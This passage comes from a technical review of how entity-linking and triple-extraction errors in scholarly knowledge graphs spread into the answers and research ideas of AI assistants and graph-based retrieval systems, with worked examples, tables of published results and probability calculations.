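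Judging models can do much worse than this on subtle errors. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) examined the reverse task, in which models turn triples into sentences. A human annotator found 12 outputs that added unsupported details, and the judging models flagged only one of them. The same judges caught most omissions. Of one model's 11 outputs that omitted a triple, one judge found 10 and the other found 9. If the judge in Huang and colleagues' audit had caught only one error in twelve, the true error rate would be nearly 12%. This assumption is pessimistic because the task was different and the audit's judge could compare each object with the full paper. Having experts check a random sample of unflagged objects would narrow the range. If they found no errors in 300, for example, the error rate among unflagged objects would probably be below 1%.

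The audit covered about 39 objects per paper, so even an error rate of 0.97% would leave nearly a third of papers with at least one error if errors occurred independently.

### The errors that remain

Most of the confirmed errors in the Large Knowledge Model are real details from the source paper that are connected wrongly. The errors that Huang and colleagues list include correct numbers attached to the wrong object, miscounts, reversed directions and findings attributed to an experiment that does not support them.

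Language models now copy numbers from papers reliably. Ritzert had six models extract results from the same ten papers. Excluding one dataset with inconsistent units, the models' values differed by more than rounding in only 30 of 16,298 comparisons. These differences came from mistakes such as mixing up rows, columns or versions of a method. In one paper, a method called LINKX scored 84.71% and its variant LINKX Minibatch scored 84.50%. A program that checked only whether a number occurred in the paper would accept a graph entry that gave 84.50% as the score for LINKX.

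A reversed comparison can be just as hard to notice. Zhang and Zhang cite a sentence reporting that a method called Struct-LP beat the baseline but did worse than another method, G-Re-Rank. T5 correctly identified G-Re-Rank as the better method, while a smaller model found no relation between the two. A reversed triple would name both methods correctly but lead a research assistant to recommend the worse one. Jansen's graph contains some reversals too. Of 149 proposed prerequisites that were checked, 10 were wrong, mainly because the connection was weak or because the software had reversed which contribution depended on the other. Checking types would not catch these reversals, because both ends of the edge are contributions.

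Other errors involve coreference, where two expressions refer to the same thing. Suppose a paper describes two methods and then states that "this approach" halves the error rate. A model that misreads the phrase will credit the wrong method. Zhang and Zhang tested for such errors using pairs of entities in different sentences. T5 made fewer coreference errors than a smaller model on abstracts, but on full papers it made more errors than either of two versions of Llama 2, another open model. A test on abstracts may therefore be a poor guide to which model will work best on full papers.

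A triple can also leave out the condition under which a finding holds, such as a particular region, period or experimental setting. Without that condition, the finding can appear to contradict another paper. Abolhasani and colleagues store such conditions with the relation. Acharya and colleagues give experiments, metrics and results their own nodes, and discard a statement if the graph cannot express its condition.

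Variants of a method cause both omissions and incorrect merges. In Ritzert's test, three of the six language models extracted all 26 results from one table, while the other three skipped the same nine variants, probably misclassifying them as side experiments. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that an extraction is complete. The leaderboard's software sometimes gave one variant the name of the basic method but kept another variant from the same table separate.

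Decisions about which names refer to the same method can affect conclusions about a whole field. Ritzert reports that 67% of the papers analysed included at least one result significantly worse than a score another paper had already published for the same method. This is evidence that researchers often compare new methods with weak versions of old ones. But the analysis treats "GCN", "GCN*" and "GCN (tuned)" as one method, and Ritzert acknowledges that it is unclear how much a method can change before it needs a new name. Some of the apparently weak results may therefore come from papers that used the same name for different methods.

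## How AI research assistants use annotated graphs

An annotation error can mislead a research assistant only if the assistant uses the annotation. The table shows the steps at which it might.

| Step | What the assistant uses | Possible effect of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a question into a query | Identifiers for the people, papers or methods in the question | An answer about something else, or no answer |
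| Filtering by topic | Topic labels | Relevant papers disappear from the results |
| Following edges | Citations, or concepts that papers share | The assistant reads unrelated papers or misses related ones |
| Checking whether an idea is new | Search results for similar work | An old idea looks new |
| Generating ideas | Concepts that occur together in papers | The assistant combines concepts that no paper has connected |

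Topic filters are especially risky because an assistant cannot read the papers they remove. A wrong edge, by contrast, may only bring in an irrelevant paper, which the assistant can discard after reading the abstract.

### Answering questions from a graph

To answer a question from a graph such as DBLP, a program usually writes a query in SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF data. *NLQxform* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about how many papers Ruijie Wang and Luca Rossetto wrote together. A language model turns the question into a draft query that still contains the two names. DBLP's search service supplies an identifier for each name, and the program corrects the draft by comparing it with queries from its training data. It then runs the query, which returns 1.

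If the search finds several people with the same name, NLQxform tries them in order and keeps the first query that returns an answer. This corrects some linking errors, because a query about the wrong person often returns nothing. It doesn't help with a request for the papers of "Wei Li", because a query about almost any author with that name would return a plausible list. DBLP numbers authors who share a name, and the identifier of one Wei Li ends in 131.

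A query with a wrong identifier can also match nothing and still return what looks like a real answer. In SPARQL, when nothing matches, a count query returns 0 and a yes/no query returns "false". One question in the DBLP-QuAD dataset is whether Stefan Szeider has an ORCID iD. A program that linked his name to a different author with no ORCID iD would answer "no".

Sometimes the error is in the text of a label. *Leveraging LLMs in Scholarly Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2023) gives an example from ORKG in which the reference query searched for "Jacquard dataset" with a space before the first word. The language model left out the space, so its query found nothing.

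Language models can also invent identifiers. *LLM-based SPARQL Query Generation from Natural Language over Federated Knowledge Graphs* (2024) names this as the main weakness of a system for bioinformatics databases. The system's developers planned to add an index of real entities so the model could look up an identifier before using it.

### How much of the failure comes from linking

None of these evaluations measures what share of wrong answers comes from linking, but some show how often a system fails when linking is not the problem. *DBLP-QuAD* (2023), which introduced the dataset, tested a language model that received the correct entities and relations with each question. Its answers had an F1 of 0.87, so even perfect linking left a sizeable loss. NLQxform, which did its own linking, had an F1 of 0.85 on a different set of 500 questions in a 2023 competition.

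NLQxform had a lower F1 for linking (0.80) than for answers, partly because Wang and colleagues' linking results included candidates that had not led to a valid query. In the same competition, the system in Bustamante and Takeda's *SPARQL Generation with Entity Pre-trained GPT for KG Question Answering* (2024) had a slightly higher linking F1 of 0.81 but an answer F1 of just 0.009. Their very small model had learned the structure of the queries but could not reliably copy an identifier that was missing from its training questions. Current models are far larger, so this result mainly shows that linking scores do not reliably predict answer scores.

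These tests may also make linking look easier than it is. DBLP-QuAD's developers acknowledge that its questions generally give a paper's full title, whereas people often use a short name such as "BERT" or "GPT-3".

Fitch (2026), in *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution*, gives the most detailed list of failures. Fitch gave an open language model, Qwen3.6-27B, a full description of the graph's vocabulary and had it write each query in one attempt. On a revised set of 1,000 DBLP questions, the results contained the reference answer 899 times. The 101 failures were:

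- 24 questions about citations
- 23 questions that required counting or similar calculations
- 22 questions that needed data from other graphs
- 3 questions about the structure of the graph itself
- 29 individual errors with no common cause

Linking is not on the list because Fitch excluded it from the test. Many DBLP authors share a name, and the original questions often gave no way to tell which one was meant, so Fitch added identifiers to 266 of them. The same system had matched 57.6% of the reference answers on the original questions. But Fitch also reworded the questions and repaired the reference queries, and did not test these changes separately, so the 32-point gain does not measure linking errors.

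The 24 citation failures involve identifiers, but the fault is in the graph, not in how the system read the question. DBLP and OpenCitations, the database that supplies the citations, use different identifiers for the same paper. Only 71% of DBLP publications have an OpenCitations identifier, and the system's results differed from the reference answers where the match was missing. *GRASP* (2025), which describes a system that explores a graph before writing its query, also reports trouble with this arrangement. It found no dominant cause of failure across the graphs it tested.

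Fitch's system also answered 98 of 100 questions about SemOpenAlex correctly, compared with 86 for the best earlier system. The earlier system had received the matching identifiers in its prompt, which *Automating SPARQL Query Translations between DBpedia and Wikidata* (2025) calls essential for a fair baseline. Fitch's system failed on two questions, both about papers that two people "published". The model looked for papers they had written together, but the reference answer included papers by either person.

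Reference queries can be faulty too. *GGC* (2026) reports that 43 of the 513 test queries in SciQA, a set of questions about ORKG, would not run in its test environment. To measure the effect of linking, researchers would have to run one system twice on the same questions, once with its own links and once with correct identifiers. Better linking would probably help, since the highest linking F1 that Wang and colleagues list for the 2023 competition was 0.84.

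### ResearchAgent

*ResearchAgent* (Baek, Jauhar and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that uses entity links to generate research ideas instead of answering questions. It starts from one well-cited paper and proposes a research problem, a method and an experiment. It also uses papers connected to the first by citations, choosing those with the most similar abstracts. The paper and citation data come from Semantic Scholar, a large academic search service.

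The assistant then adds a list of entities that do not appear in these papers, to bring in outside concepts. GPT-4 writes the idea from the papers and the list. When prompted further, GPT-4 reviews the idea and suggests changes, and the scores stop improving after about three rounds.

To prepare for this, Baek and colleagues ran the entity linker BLINK on the titles and abstracts of 50,091 papers. They did not train it on scientific text, and its F1 on science abstracts was only 29% in the comparison described earlier. BLINK found about three entities per paper. A table called the knowledge store records how often each entity occurs and how often each pair occurs in the same paper.

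The assistant scores each candidate entity *e* against the entities *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on that BLINK found in the starting papers:

score(*e*) = P(*e*) × P(*e*₁ | *e*) × P(*e*₂ | *e*) × …

P(*e*) is how common the candidate is in the store. P(*e*₁ | *e*) is roughly the share of the candidate's papers that also contain *e*₁. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, with the simplifying assumption that entities occur independently. The assistant adds the highest-scoring candidates to the prompt, and each published example lists 30 of them.

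For a paper on small language models, the list includes "London, Midland and Scottish Railway", "LMS color space" and "Learning management system". BLINK probably misread "LMs", a common abbreviation for language models. At least nine of the 30 entries look like misread names or abbreviations. A list for a paper on the fruit fly's brain includes "Romani people", probably because "gypsy" is the name of a piece of mobile DNA in flies. It also includes "Ventral nerve cord" and "Virtual Network Computing", which share the initials VNC.

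Baek and colleagues cite these examples as evidence that BLINK can extract key scientific entities. Many entries fit, such as "Reinforcement learning" and "CRISPR", but the lists are also evidence of frequent linking errors.

### Following one wrong link

Suppose a store covers 50,000 papers, and the starting papers contain two entities, question answering and natural language processing. Ten papers in the store are about the London, Midland and Scottish Railway, and none contains either entity. BLINK then wrongly links "LMs" to the railway in one abstract that contains both entities. The table shows how the railway's score changes after this error and after 50 similar ones, with a suitable entity for comparison. All the numbers are invented.

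| Candidate | Papers | Share with question answering | Share with language processing | Score × 1 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Railway, no wrong links | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Railway, 1 wrong link | 11 | 9% | 9% | 1.8 |
| Railway, 50 wrong links | 60 | 50% | 40% | 240 |
| Reading comprehension | 40 | 60% | 30% | 144 |

After a single error, the railway scores about 80 times lower than reading comprehension and is unlikely to reach the prompt. After 50 errors, it scores higher. The formula therefore offers some protection against isolated errors but little against a linker that mislinks the same abbreviation in many papers.

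A wrong link in the starting papers could do more damage, because it adds a factor to every candidate's score. If BLINK linked a term in those papers to the railway, each score would be multiplied by the share of the candidate's papers that mention the railway. Any candidate that had never shared a paper with the railway would score zero. The software presumably replaces zeros with small values, since a long list of starting entities would otherwise eliminate almost every candidate, but Baek and colleagues mention only that they normalise the counts.

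If the prompt includes the railway, GPT-4 may ignore it, because the prompt also includes a warning that some entities may be irrelevant. GPT-4 could also propose something unhelpful, such as testing small language models on old railway timetables. The review prompts contain the starting papers but not the entity list, so they would not show that the railway came from a misread abbreviation.

In the published example, GPT-4 proposed adapting small language models to answer questions in languages with little training data, and the railway entry had no visible effect on the proposal. For the fruit-fly paper, it proposed using CRISPR to alter the genes PINK1 and Parkin. CRISPR and both genes were on the list. GPT-4 used sensible entries and ignored the odd ones in these examples, but the developers chose them.

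### Removing the entities

Baek and colleagues also removed the entities, or replaced them with random ones, and had GPT-4 score the resulting ideas from 1 to 5.

| Information added to the starting paper | Problem | Method | Experiment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Related papers and selected entities | 4.52 | 4.28 | 4.18 |
| Related papers and random entities | 4.41 | 4.19 | 4.13 |
| Related papers only | 4.35 | 4.13 | 4.02 |
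| Selected entities only | 4.26 | 4.08 | 3.97 |
| Nothing | 4.20 | 4.03 | 3.92 |

Selected entities raised the scores by 0.15 to 0.17 points. Random entities raised them by 0.06 to 0.11, between a third and two-thirds as much. Baek and colleagues suggest that the model can filter out noise and still gain something from random entities. If so, even a very inaccurate linker would lower these scores only slightly.

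This is weaker evidence about the quality of the ideas because GPT-4 both wrote and scored them, and an irrelevant concept could make an idea seem more original without making it more useful. Ten researchers who rated ideas based on their own papers also preferred the full system to the version without entities, but the reported human ratings do not cover ideas generated with random entities. Random entities are also easier to ignore than plausible mistakes. An AI assistant working on a biology paper would probably disregard "railway", but it might well use "microbiological culture" where "cell culture" was correct.

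### Assistants that build their own graphs

Several later assistants extract their own graphs from papers. In *Synergistic AI Agents*, Chand, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue for combining graphs with language models because language models tend to favour statements that occur often, whereas a graph can preserve "with full authority" a fact that only one paper mentions. They give no measurements, and a false triple extracted from one paper would have as much authority in the graph as a true one.

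Idea2Story (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) builds its graph in advance from about 13,000 papers accepted at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. A language model extracts each paper's main methods in a general form. The software groups similar methods under one name and adds an edge between methods that occur in the same paper. When someone describes a rough idea, the assistant retrieves common combinations of methods from the graph instead of rereading the papers.

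This saves time, but the assistant can reuse an extraction error whenever someone asks about a related subject. A false merge would be particularly misleading. If the software gave two different methods the same name, the graph could link methods that no paper had combined. The assistant would then treat the combination as proven, because Idea2Story uses these links as evidence that methods work together.

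Xu and colleagues do not report how accurate the extraction is. For three research ideas, they compared Idea2Story's proposals with those from the same language model working without the graph. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, chose Idea2Story's proposals as better each time. Three cases are too few to show how often the graph helps or misleads.

*Graph2Idea* (Li, Tu and Han, 2026) builds a new graph for each request. It starts with a paper's title and abstract, selects 12 related papers and adds up to three references from each. A language model extracts triples from the titles and abstracts, using relations such as "uses", "improves" and "limited by". The assistant then generates up to 32 ideas from small groups of these triples. An extraction error affects only the current request, but the assistant may make the same error again.

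Li and colleagues tested the system on 40 papers about language processing. An automatic check rated 52% of its ideas as new, compared with 50% when the model received the papers as ordinary text instead of a graph. That difference could easily be due to chance, since each version produced at most 1,280 ideas. Quality and feasibility scores each fell by 0.01 without the graph. Skipping the step in which the model plans a research direction lowered the share of new ideas more, to 47%.

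The graph may therefore contribute little to Graph2Idea's results, in which case more accurate triples would have limited benefit. A wrong graph could still be worse than none. Li and colleagues did not test this, but they acknowledge that the system depends on the quality of the extracted triples.

*TrustResearcher* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes another assistant that builds a graph for each request. It looks for ideas by following paths through the graph, using 20 of the entities with the most edges. This could magnify the effect of false merges, because an entity that wrongly combines two others has the edges of both and is more likely to be among the 20.

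### Checking whether an idea is new

These assistants mostly check novelty by comparing texts. In Graph2Idea's evaluation, a language model writes a search query for each idea, retrieves 25 papers, keeps the ten most relevant and judges whether they already cover the idea. TrustResearcher compares numerical representations of each idea and the papers it has retrieved, and keeps the idea if its similarity to every retrieved paper is below 0.7.

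A wrong topic label has no direct effect on either comparison. The search is the weak point, because an idea will pass if the search misses the paper that first proposed it. That paper may use a different name for the same method. Shared labels such as MeSH headings can solve this problem, so an assistant that ignores labels avoids their errors but loses this benefit.

In novelty checks, false annotations do much less harm than missing ones, because the model can identify an irrelevant search result by reading it.

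### Which databases assistants use

The table shows where four research systems get their papers and which annotations they use.

| Assistant | Source of papers | Annotations used to generate ideas |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchAgent | Semantic Scholar | Citations and BLINK's entity links |
| Idea2Story | NeurIPS and ICLR | Methods extracted by a language model |
| Graph2Idea | A new search for each request | Citations and triples extracted by a language model |
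| TrustResearcher | Semantic Scholar | Entities and relations extracted by a language model |

None of these assistants' developers describes using OpenAlex topics or MeSH headings to select papers. An assistant may also use an annotated database without using its annotations. *Construction of the Literature Graph in Semantic Scholar* (2018) describes an entity linker that could determine whether "ILP" meant inductive logic programming or integer linear programming. Baek and colleagues took papers and citations from Semantic Scholar but made their own entity links with BLINK.

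These systems are experimental, so they are a poor guide to the assistants that most researchers use. Knowing which database a commercial assistant searches would not show whether it uses the annotations either. An assistant that searches OpenAlex might filter by topic without telling the user, or it might use only titles, abstracts and citations, in which case a wrong topic label would not affect it. Developers would need to document which fields their software uses for searching, filtering and ranking.

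### What full text changes

An assistant that reads full papers depends much less on labels. If a wrong label brings an irrelevant paper into the results, the assistant can recognise the mistake from the text. It can also find a paper's methods, results and limitations without extracted triples. Graph2Idea's test supports this because it found a small difference between graphs and ordinary text, although that system used only titles and abstracts.

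Labels still matter when an assistant uses them to decide which papers to read, especially if it reads only a few dozen from a collection of millions. If a paper isn't retrieved because its label is wrong, the assistant cannot catch the error by reading that paper. Searching the text as well as the labels reduces this risk.

Full text also helps little with questions about the collection as a whole. DBLP-QuAD includes questions about how many of a paper's authors work at a certain university, and which of them has published the most. An assistant with the paper's full text would still need correct author and institution records to answer them.

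## How annotation errors spread into search results and answers

A research assistant often needs several annotations to be right at once. Suppose it must follow *k* links in a row to reach an answer, and each link is right with probability *p*. If the errors are independent, so that one wrong link makes the others neither more nor less likely to be wrong, then:

P(every link is right) = *pᵏ*

If 90% of links are right, a chain of three links is right 73% of the time (0.9³) and a chain of five is right 59% of the time. For 90% of three-link chains to be right, about 96.5% of links would have to be right.

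The same calculation applies to a search that requires several labels, as in the earlier example with three MeSH headings. With two labels at 80% recall each, the search finds 64% of the relevant papers (0.8²). The calculation also applies when an assistant uses links and labels together. By the estimates given earlier, about 92% of citations and 82% of primary topics in OpenAlex are right. If an assistant follows a citation and then relies on the cited paper's topic, both would be right about 75% of the time.

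### When errors are not independent

A search that requires two labels misses fewer relevant papers when both labels are missing from the same papers. If each label has 80% recall, the search finds 80% of the relevant papers when the misses overlap completely and 60% when they don't overlap at all. For a chain of three links, each with 90% recall, the range is 70% to 90%.

Errors by a single linker are usually correlated, because the program tends to link similar phrases in the same way. BLINK, for example, probably read "LMs" as a railway company instead of language models. If a linker gets 10% of its links wrong and the errors are scattered, every question has a modest chance of failing. If the errors all involve a few ambiguous abbreviations, questions about those abbreviations will nearly always fail, while other questions will nearly always succeed. The average error rate is the same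 in both cases, so it is a poor guide to how well a graph covers any one subject.

A graph may also contain several paths to the same answer. With *m* independent paths of *k* links each:

P(at least one path is right) = 1 − (1 − *pᵏ*)*ᵐ*

If each link in a knowledge graph has a 90% chance of being correct, a three-link path has a 73% chance of being entirely correct. Adding a second, independent three-link path raises the chance that at least one is correct to 93%. But paths that answer the same question often start from the same name. If the two paths share their first link, the chance is 87%, and adding more paths that share it can't raise the chance above 90%, because they all fail if that link is wrong.

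Extra paths help more with missing links than with false ones. If each path has a 10% chance of leading to a wrong answer, an assistant that accepts answers from any of three independent paths has a 27% chance of accepting at least one wrong answer. It could require two paths to agree, but it would then lose every finding that only one path supports, as drug-discovery projects do when they discard single-source triples.

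### False links and missing links

A false link leads an assistant to the wrong evidence, while a missing link breaks a chain of links or keeps a relevant paper out of the results. The assistant can often recognise a false link by reading the evidence, but it can't tell from a list of 40 papers whether the database holds 40 relevant papers or 60. A false label can also hide papers if a search excludes everything with that label, as MEDLINE filters do to remove animal studies.

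A missing link can also produce a wrong answer instead of no answer. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, point out that a retrieval system ranks the candidates it has and follows the best one's links to further evidence. If the right link is missing, the best remaining candidate may be wrong. The resulting chain of evidence looks complete, although one of its steps has no support. They call this retrieval hallucination, and they use the term retrieval drift for cases where a false link leads the system off course.

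### Errors that different models share

Ma and colleagues manually checked the triples that five language models had extracted from the sentences needed to answer 600 questions. The models made the same kinds of error in different proportions. The table gives an example of each main kind.

| Error | Fact in the text | Result in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Relation too general | Jeremy Renner was a nominee for an Academy Award | Renner – associated with – Academy Award |
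| Wrong pair of entities | Karl Marx was born in Trier and studied in Bonn | Trier – related to – Bonn |
| Reversed meaning | A report found no link between a drug and strokes | Drug – associated with – higher risk of stroke |
| Missing link | Apple designed the A15 Bionic chip | No triple |
| Missing qualifier | Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 | Musk – founded – SpaceX |

The first three kinds of error add misleading information, and the last two omit information. An overly general relation is the mildest of the first three, since the two entities really are connected.

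To measure the effect on answers, Ma and colleagues had each model build a graph from the same text with the same prompt. They then ran five retrieval systems on every graph, using 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. These general-knowledge questions usually require combining facts from several passages. The table compares the graph from Qwen-3-1.7B, the smallest model, with the one from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. F1 here measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer.

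| Retrieval system | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LightRAG | 4.8 → 28.2 | 2.4 → 8.6 | 10.4 → 17.3 |
| HippoRAG2 | 22.8 → 66.2 | 17.6 → 43.1 | 47.8 → 58.6 |
| GFM-RAG | 28.5 → 70.4 | 17.4 → 38.7 | 60.2 → 74.0 |
| NeuroPath | 34.2 → 66.2 | 22.8 → 44.4 | 60.0 → 71.0 |
| CS-RAG | 66.4 → 70.6 | 41.9 → 45.6 | 68.8 → 71.6 |

On HotpotQA, HippoRAG2's F1 fell by about two-thirds when it used the worse graph. The F1 of CS-RAG, which Ma and colleagues designed, fell by only four points. CS-RAG's advantage was much smaller on the better graph, and GFM-RAG beat it on 2WikiMultihopQA. All five models that built the graphs are now old, and Qwen-3-1.7B was small even at release. A current large model would probably build a better graph, so the first figure in each cell is closer to a worst case than to normal performance.

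### Checking candidates and falling back on text

CS-RAG has a language model split the question into simple patterns with blanks, such as "Apollo 13 – nominated for – ?award". The model also lists other ways to express the relation, such as "up for". CS-RAG then finds Apollo 13 in the graph, collects the triples directly connected to it and keeps those with a similar relation. A second model scores these candidates, and CS-RAG converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

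The program then tests whether a few candidates stand out from the rest. It calculates the effective number of candidates from their probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on:

N = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

N is about 1.5 for probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and about 2.9 for 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The threshold for HotpotQA is 2.0, so the program would accept the first set and use its entities to fill in the next pattern. It would reject the second set, search the original text for that step and stop following links from those candidates.

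This test measures the scoring model's confidence, not whether a triple is true, so a false triple that closely matches the question can pass easily. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the accepted steps with the reference evidence. In 5% to 18% of these steps, depending on the graph and the question set, the evidence supported none of the candidates.

CS-RAG handles bad graphs largely by using them less. On the graph from Qwen-3-1.7B, only 14% to 18% of steps passed the test, and text supplied the evidence for the rest. On a graph from GPT-4o-mini, 45% to 62% passed. Even on the GPT-4o-mini graph, a stricter threshold often gave better answers. On MuSiQue, F1 was 47.9 when 26% of steps passed and 35.2 when 81% did, but the stricter setting took 8.8 seconds per question instead of 3.3. A stricter threshold also gave better answers on HotpotQA, while a middle setting worked best on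 2WikiMultihopQA.

Without the check or the fallback, F1 on HotpotQA fell from 69.8 to 64.7 with the GPT-4o-mini graph, and from 68.0 to 60.2 with a graph from a smaller model. But falling back on text is easier in these tests than it would be in a scholarly database, because each question comes with a set of candidate passages. An assistant that falls back on text to find one paper among millions must first get that paper into its search results.

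### Corrupting up to half of a graph

In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues deliberately corrupted the GPT-4o-mini graph. They gave each triple a 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% chance of corruption and repeated every setting five times. One set of tests added misleading triples by making relations vaguer, replacing an entity or reversing the meaning. Another removed triples or their qualifiers. Some tests introduced errors across the whole graph, while others did so only in triples within two links of the entities in the question.

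CS-RAG's F1 stayed almost constant in all these tests, even with half the eligible triples at risk. The other four systems' scores fell as the error rate rose. They generally fell faster when the errors were close to the entities in the question, because more of the errors then lay on paths the systems needed. Scattered errors often fell on parts of the graph unrelated to the question. A graph's overall error rate can therefore overstate or understate the risk to a particular answer.

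The 50% figure is less severe than it sounds. For each triple, the program chose at random among the kinds of corruption that could apply, and making the relation vaguer could apply to almost any triple. So at least a third of the misleading triples probably still connected the right two entities. The original passages also stayed intact, so a system that read them could still find the right answer.

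The program also corrupted each triple independently. Real linkers and extraction models repeat their mistakes, and alternative paths help less when every path contains the same mistake. The comparison of graphs from different models is therefore better evidence about real errors than the deliberate corruption, even though it covers fewer levels of damage.

### Biased statistics

Errors also affect answers to questions about a whole graph, such as how many separate research communities a field has. In *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, Cai and O'Connor (2025) measured this effect using social registers, books that list members of an elite and their clubs. They had correct graphs for Denver, 13 areas of the southern United States and Rhodesia. For each one, they extracted 28 graphs by pairing each of four programs that read the scanned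 pages with each of seven language models.

The graphs became less connected as extraction got worse. The table shows the average difference from the correct graph for the most and least accurate groups.

| Measure | F1 of 0.92 or more | F1 from 0.40 to 0.76 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of disconnected parts | +47% | +270% |
| Number of communities | +13% | +134% |
| Density (share of possible links present) | −5% | −35% |
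| Share of nodes in the largest part | −2% | −17% |
| Average shortest path in the largest part | +1% | +11% |
| Density of links between people who share a club | −5% | −40% |

Misspelled and misread names can distort a graph's structure while barely lowering its F1 score. Suppose a correct graph has 100 people, 20 clubs and 300 memberships. Its density is 300 / (100 × 20), or 15%. If the software misspells the club's name in ten memberships, each time in a new way, the graph has 30 clubs and its density falls to 10%. F1 is still 97% because only ten of the 300 memberships are wrong, but a third of the clubs in the graph do not exist, so a count of clubs would be 50% too high.

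The kinds of error varied widely between books. In the Denver book, small spelling mistakes made up 67% of the false memberships that Cai and O'Connor checked. In the Tennessee book there were none, and 49% of the false memberships linked a person to something else already in the graph. The kinds of error found in one collection may therefore be a poor guide to those in another, even when the task is the same.

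Cai and O'Connor suggest an F1 of about 0.92 as a useful threshold, because most measures were then within 8% of the correct value. The number of disconnected parts was off by more than 8%, and the size of individual clubs was off by 15% on average. The threshold comes from a simple kind of graph with only one relation, so it should not be treated as a safe level for a scholarly graph with many relations.

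They also tested whether simulated errors could replace this work. A common method removes true links at random and adds false ones between existing nodes. In the least accurate group, it raised density by 25%, whereas real errors lowered it by 35%. It also made the average path slightly shorter, while real errors made it longer. Another common method, which adds more false links to nodes that already have many, also changed both measures in the wrong direction.

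Simulations that added new nodes or misspelled existing ones usually got the direction of the effects right but exaggerated their size. Cai and O'Connor say the exaggeration was more than fourfold for every measure, but their tables show less for some measures. In the least accurate group, for example, density fell by 63% and 66% in the simulations, slightly less than twice the real fall.

Ma and colleagues' corruption test mostly changed or removed triples and did not simulate misspelled duplicates, which is another reason to treat it with caution. Scholarly graphs contain similar duplicates, such as the three OpenAlex profiles for Claudia Goldin or two names for one method. These could make a field look more fragmented than it is, and an assistant that looks for unexplored connections might then propose linking two communities that are already one.

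### Removing triples and relations

Other experiments suggest that many triples make little difference to answers. In *MemGraphRAG*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted how often each general pattern, such as "person – born in – country", occurred in a graph. They then removed 40% of the triples with rare patterns, and accuracy rose from 64.85% to 65.28%. The test probably used HippoRAG2 on medical questions, because the paper reports the same 64.85% for that combination elsewhere.

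A gain of 0.43 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The lack of visible harm from removing so many triples is more informative. Wu and colleagues conclude that many of the removed triples were off-topic, like "patient – prefers – tea" in a medical graph. But test questions tend to concern a collection's main subjects, so this test would probably not detect the loss of a rare but important finding.

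Wu and colleagues also built a cleaner graph by removing rare patterns, merging duplicates and checking contradictory triples against the source text. In one case, two documents gave different birth years for the same person, 1643 and 1645, and the software kept the year that the source passages supported. When four other retrieval systems used the cleaner graph instead of their own, their average accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 0.7 points. The choice of retrieval system mattered far more than the cleaning, since accuracy ranged from 44% to 60% across systems using the same graph.

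Cleaning mattered somewhat more in MemGraphRAG itself. Its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 69.4% to 67.0% without the step that resolves contradictions, and its accuracy on medical questions fell from 68.4% to 65.9% without the filter for rare patterns.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LinearRAG*, remove relations altogether. They blame two problems for the poor performance of many graph-based systems. The first is that a triple can misstate its source sentence. For example, a sentence stating that Einstein did *not* win the Nobel Prize for relativity can become a triple stating that he did. The second appears only when a graph combines triples from different passages. It might then list unsupervised learning, language processing and computer vision as parallel branches of AI, although the first is a technique that the other two use. The paper gives examples of both problems but does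 not count how often either occurs.

The system links each entity only to the sentences and passages that mention it. It moves from one entity to the next by finding sentences that resemble the question, and the language model infers the relation from the original text. The table compares the system with plain text retrieval and with the best system that extracts triples.

| Retrieval method | 2WikiMultihopQA | Medical questions |
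|---|---:|---:|
| Plain text, five passages | 43.0% | 61.7% |
| Best system with extracted triples | 59.9% | 60.8% |
| LinearRAG | 63.7% | 63.7% |

Triples were much better than plain retrieval for questions that combine several Wikipedia passages, but slightly worse for the medical questions. In a related test on the medical data, Zhuang and colleagues rated how relevant the retrieved text was to each question. Plain retrieval scored 63%, while the graph-based systems scored between 37% and 55%. The graph-based systems retrieved more of the necessary evidence but also more irrelevant text.

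LinearRAG also uses a different retrieval method, so its higher scores do not prove that false relations caused the difference. The medical comparison gave different results when Wu and colleagues ran it with another model for comparing texts. In their version, HippoRAG2 scored 65% and plain retrieval 61%. The two papers share an author, so they are not fully independent evidence. LinearRAG still has to recognise entities, which is harder in scientific text than in Wikipedia.

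### Irrelevant information and false information

Removing irrelevant triples reveals little about the effects of false ones. Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, tested both kinds by building graphs from faulty documents. The errors came from the documents rather than the extraction, but a language model that reads only the resulting graph has the same difficulty in either case.

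Noise moderately reduced accuracy. On questions that required several documents, GPT-4o-mini was right 88% of the time with a graph built from clean documents and 81% when 40% of the documents were noisy. The prompt told the model to rely on the documents. False information reduced accuracy far more. In another test, the model answered 96% of the questions correctly without any documents, but none when it was given false documents and the same kind of prompt. Part of this drop occurred because the model followed the instruction to rely on the documents.

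A fairer comparison gave GPT-4o-mini nearly the same prompt with either the false documents or a graph made from them. The model was right 71% of the time with the documents but only 11% with the graph. The documents may have contained clues to the error that the graph left out. When the prompt encouraged the model to use its own knowledge as well as the graph, accuracy rose to 35%, and the model reported a factual error in every case.

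GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and current models may detect more false statements, but only when they have other knowledge to compare with the graph. For a new experimental result, the source paper may be the only place to check it.

### A deep-research audit

In some assistants, the graph guides the search but does not supply the answer. *A Tale of Two Graphs* describes DualGraph, which writes long reports on open-ended questions. It collects evidence from the web, extracts a graph from it, and looks for relations that are missing or poorly supported. It then searches for these and updates the graph with the results. DualGraph writes the final report from the stored evidence, so a wrong triple does not enter the text directly.

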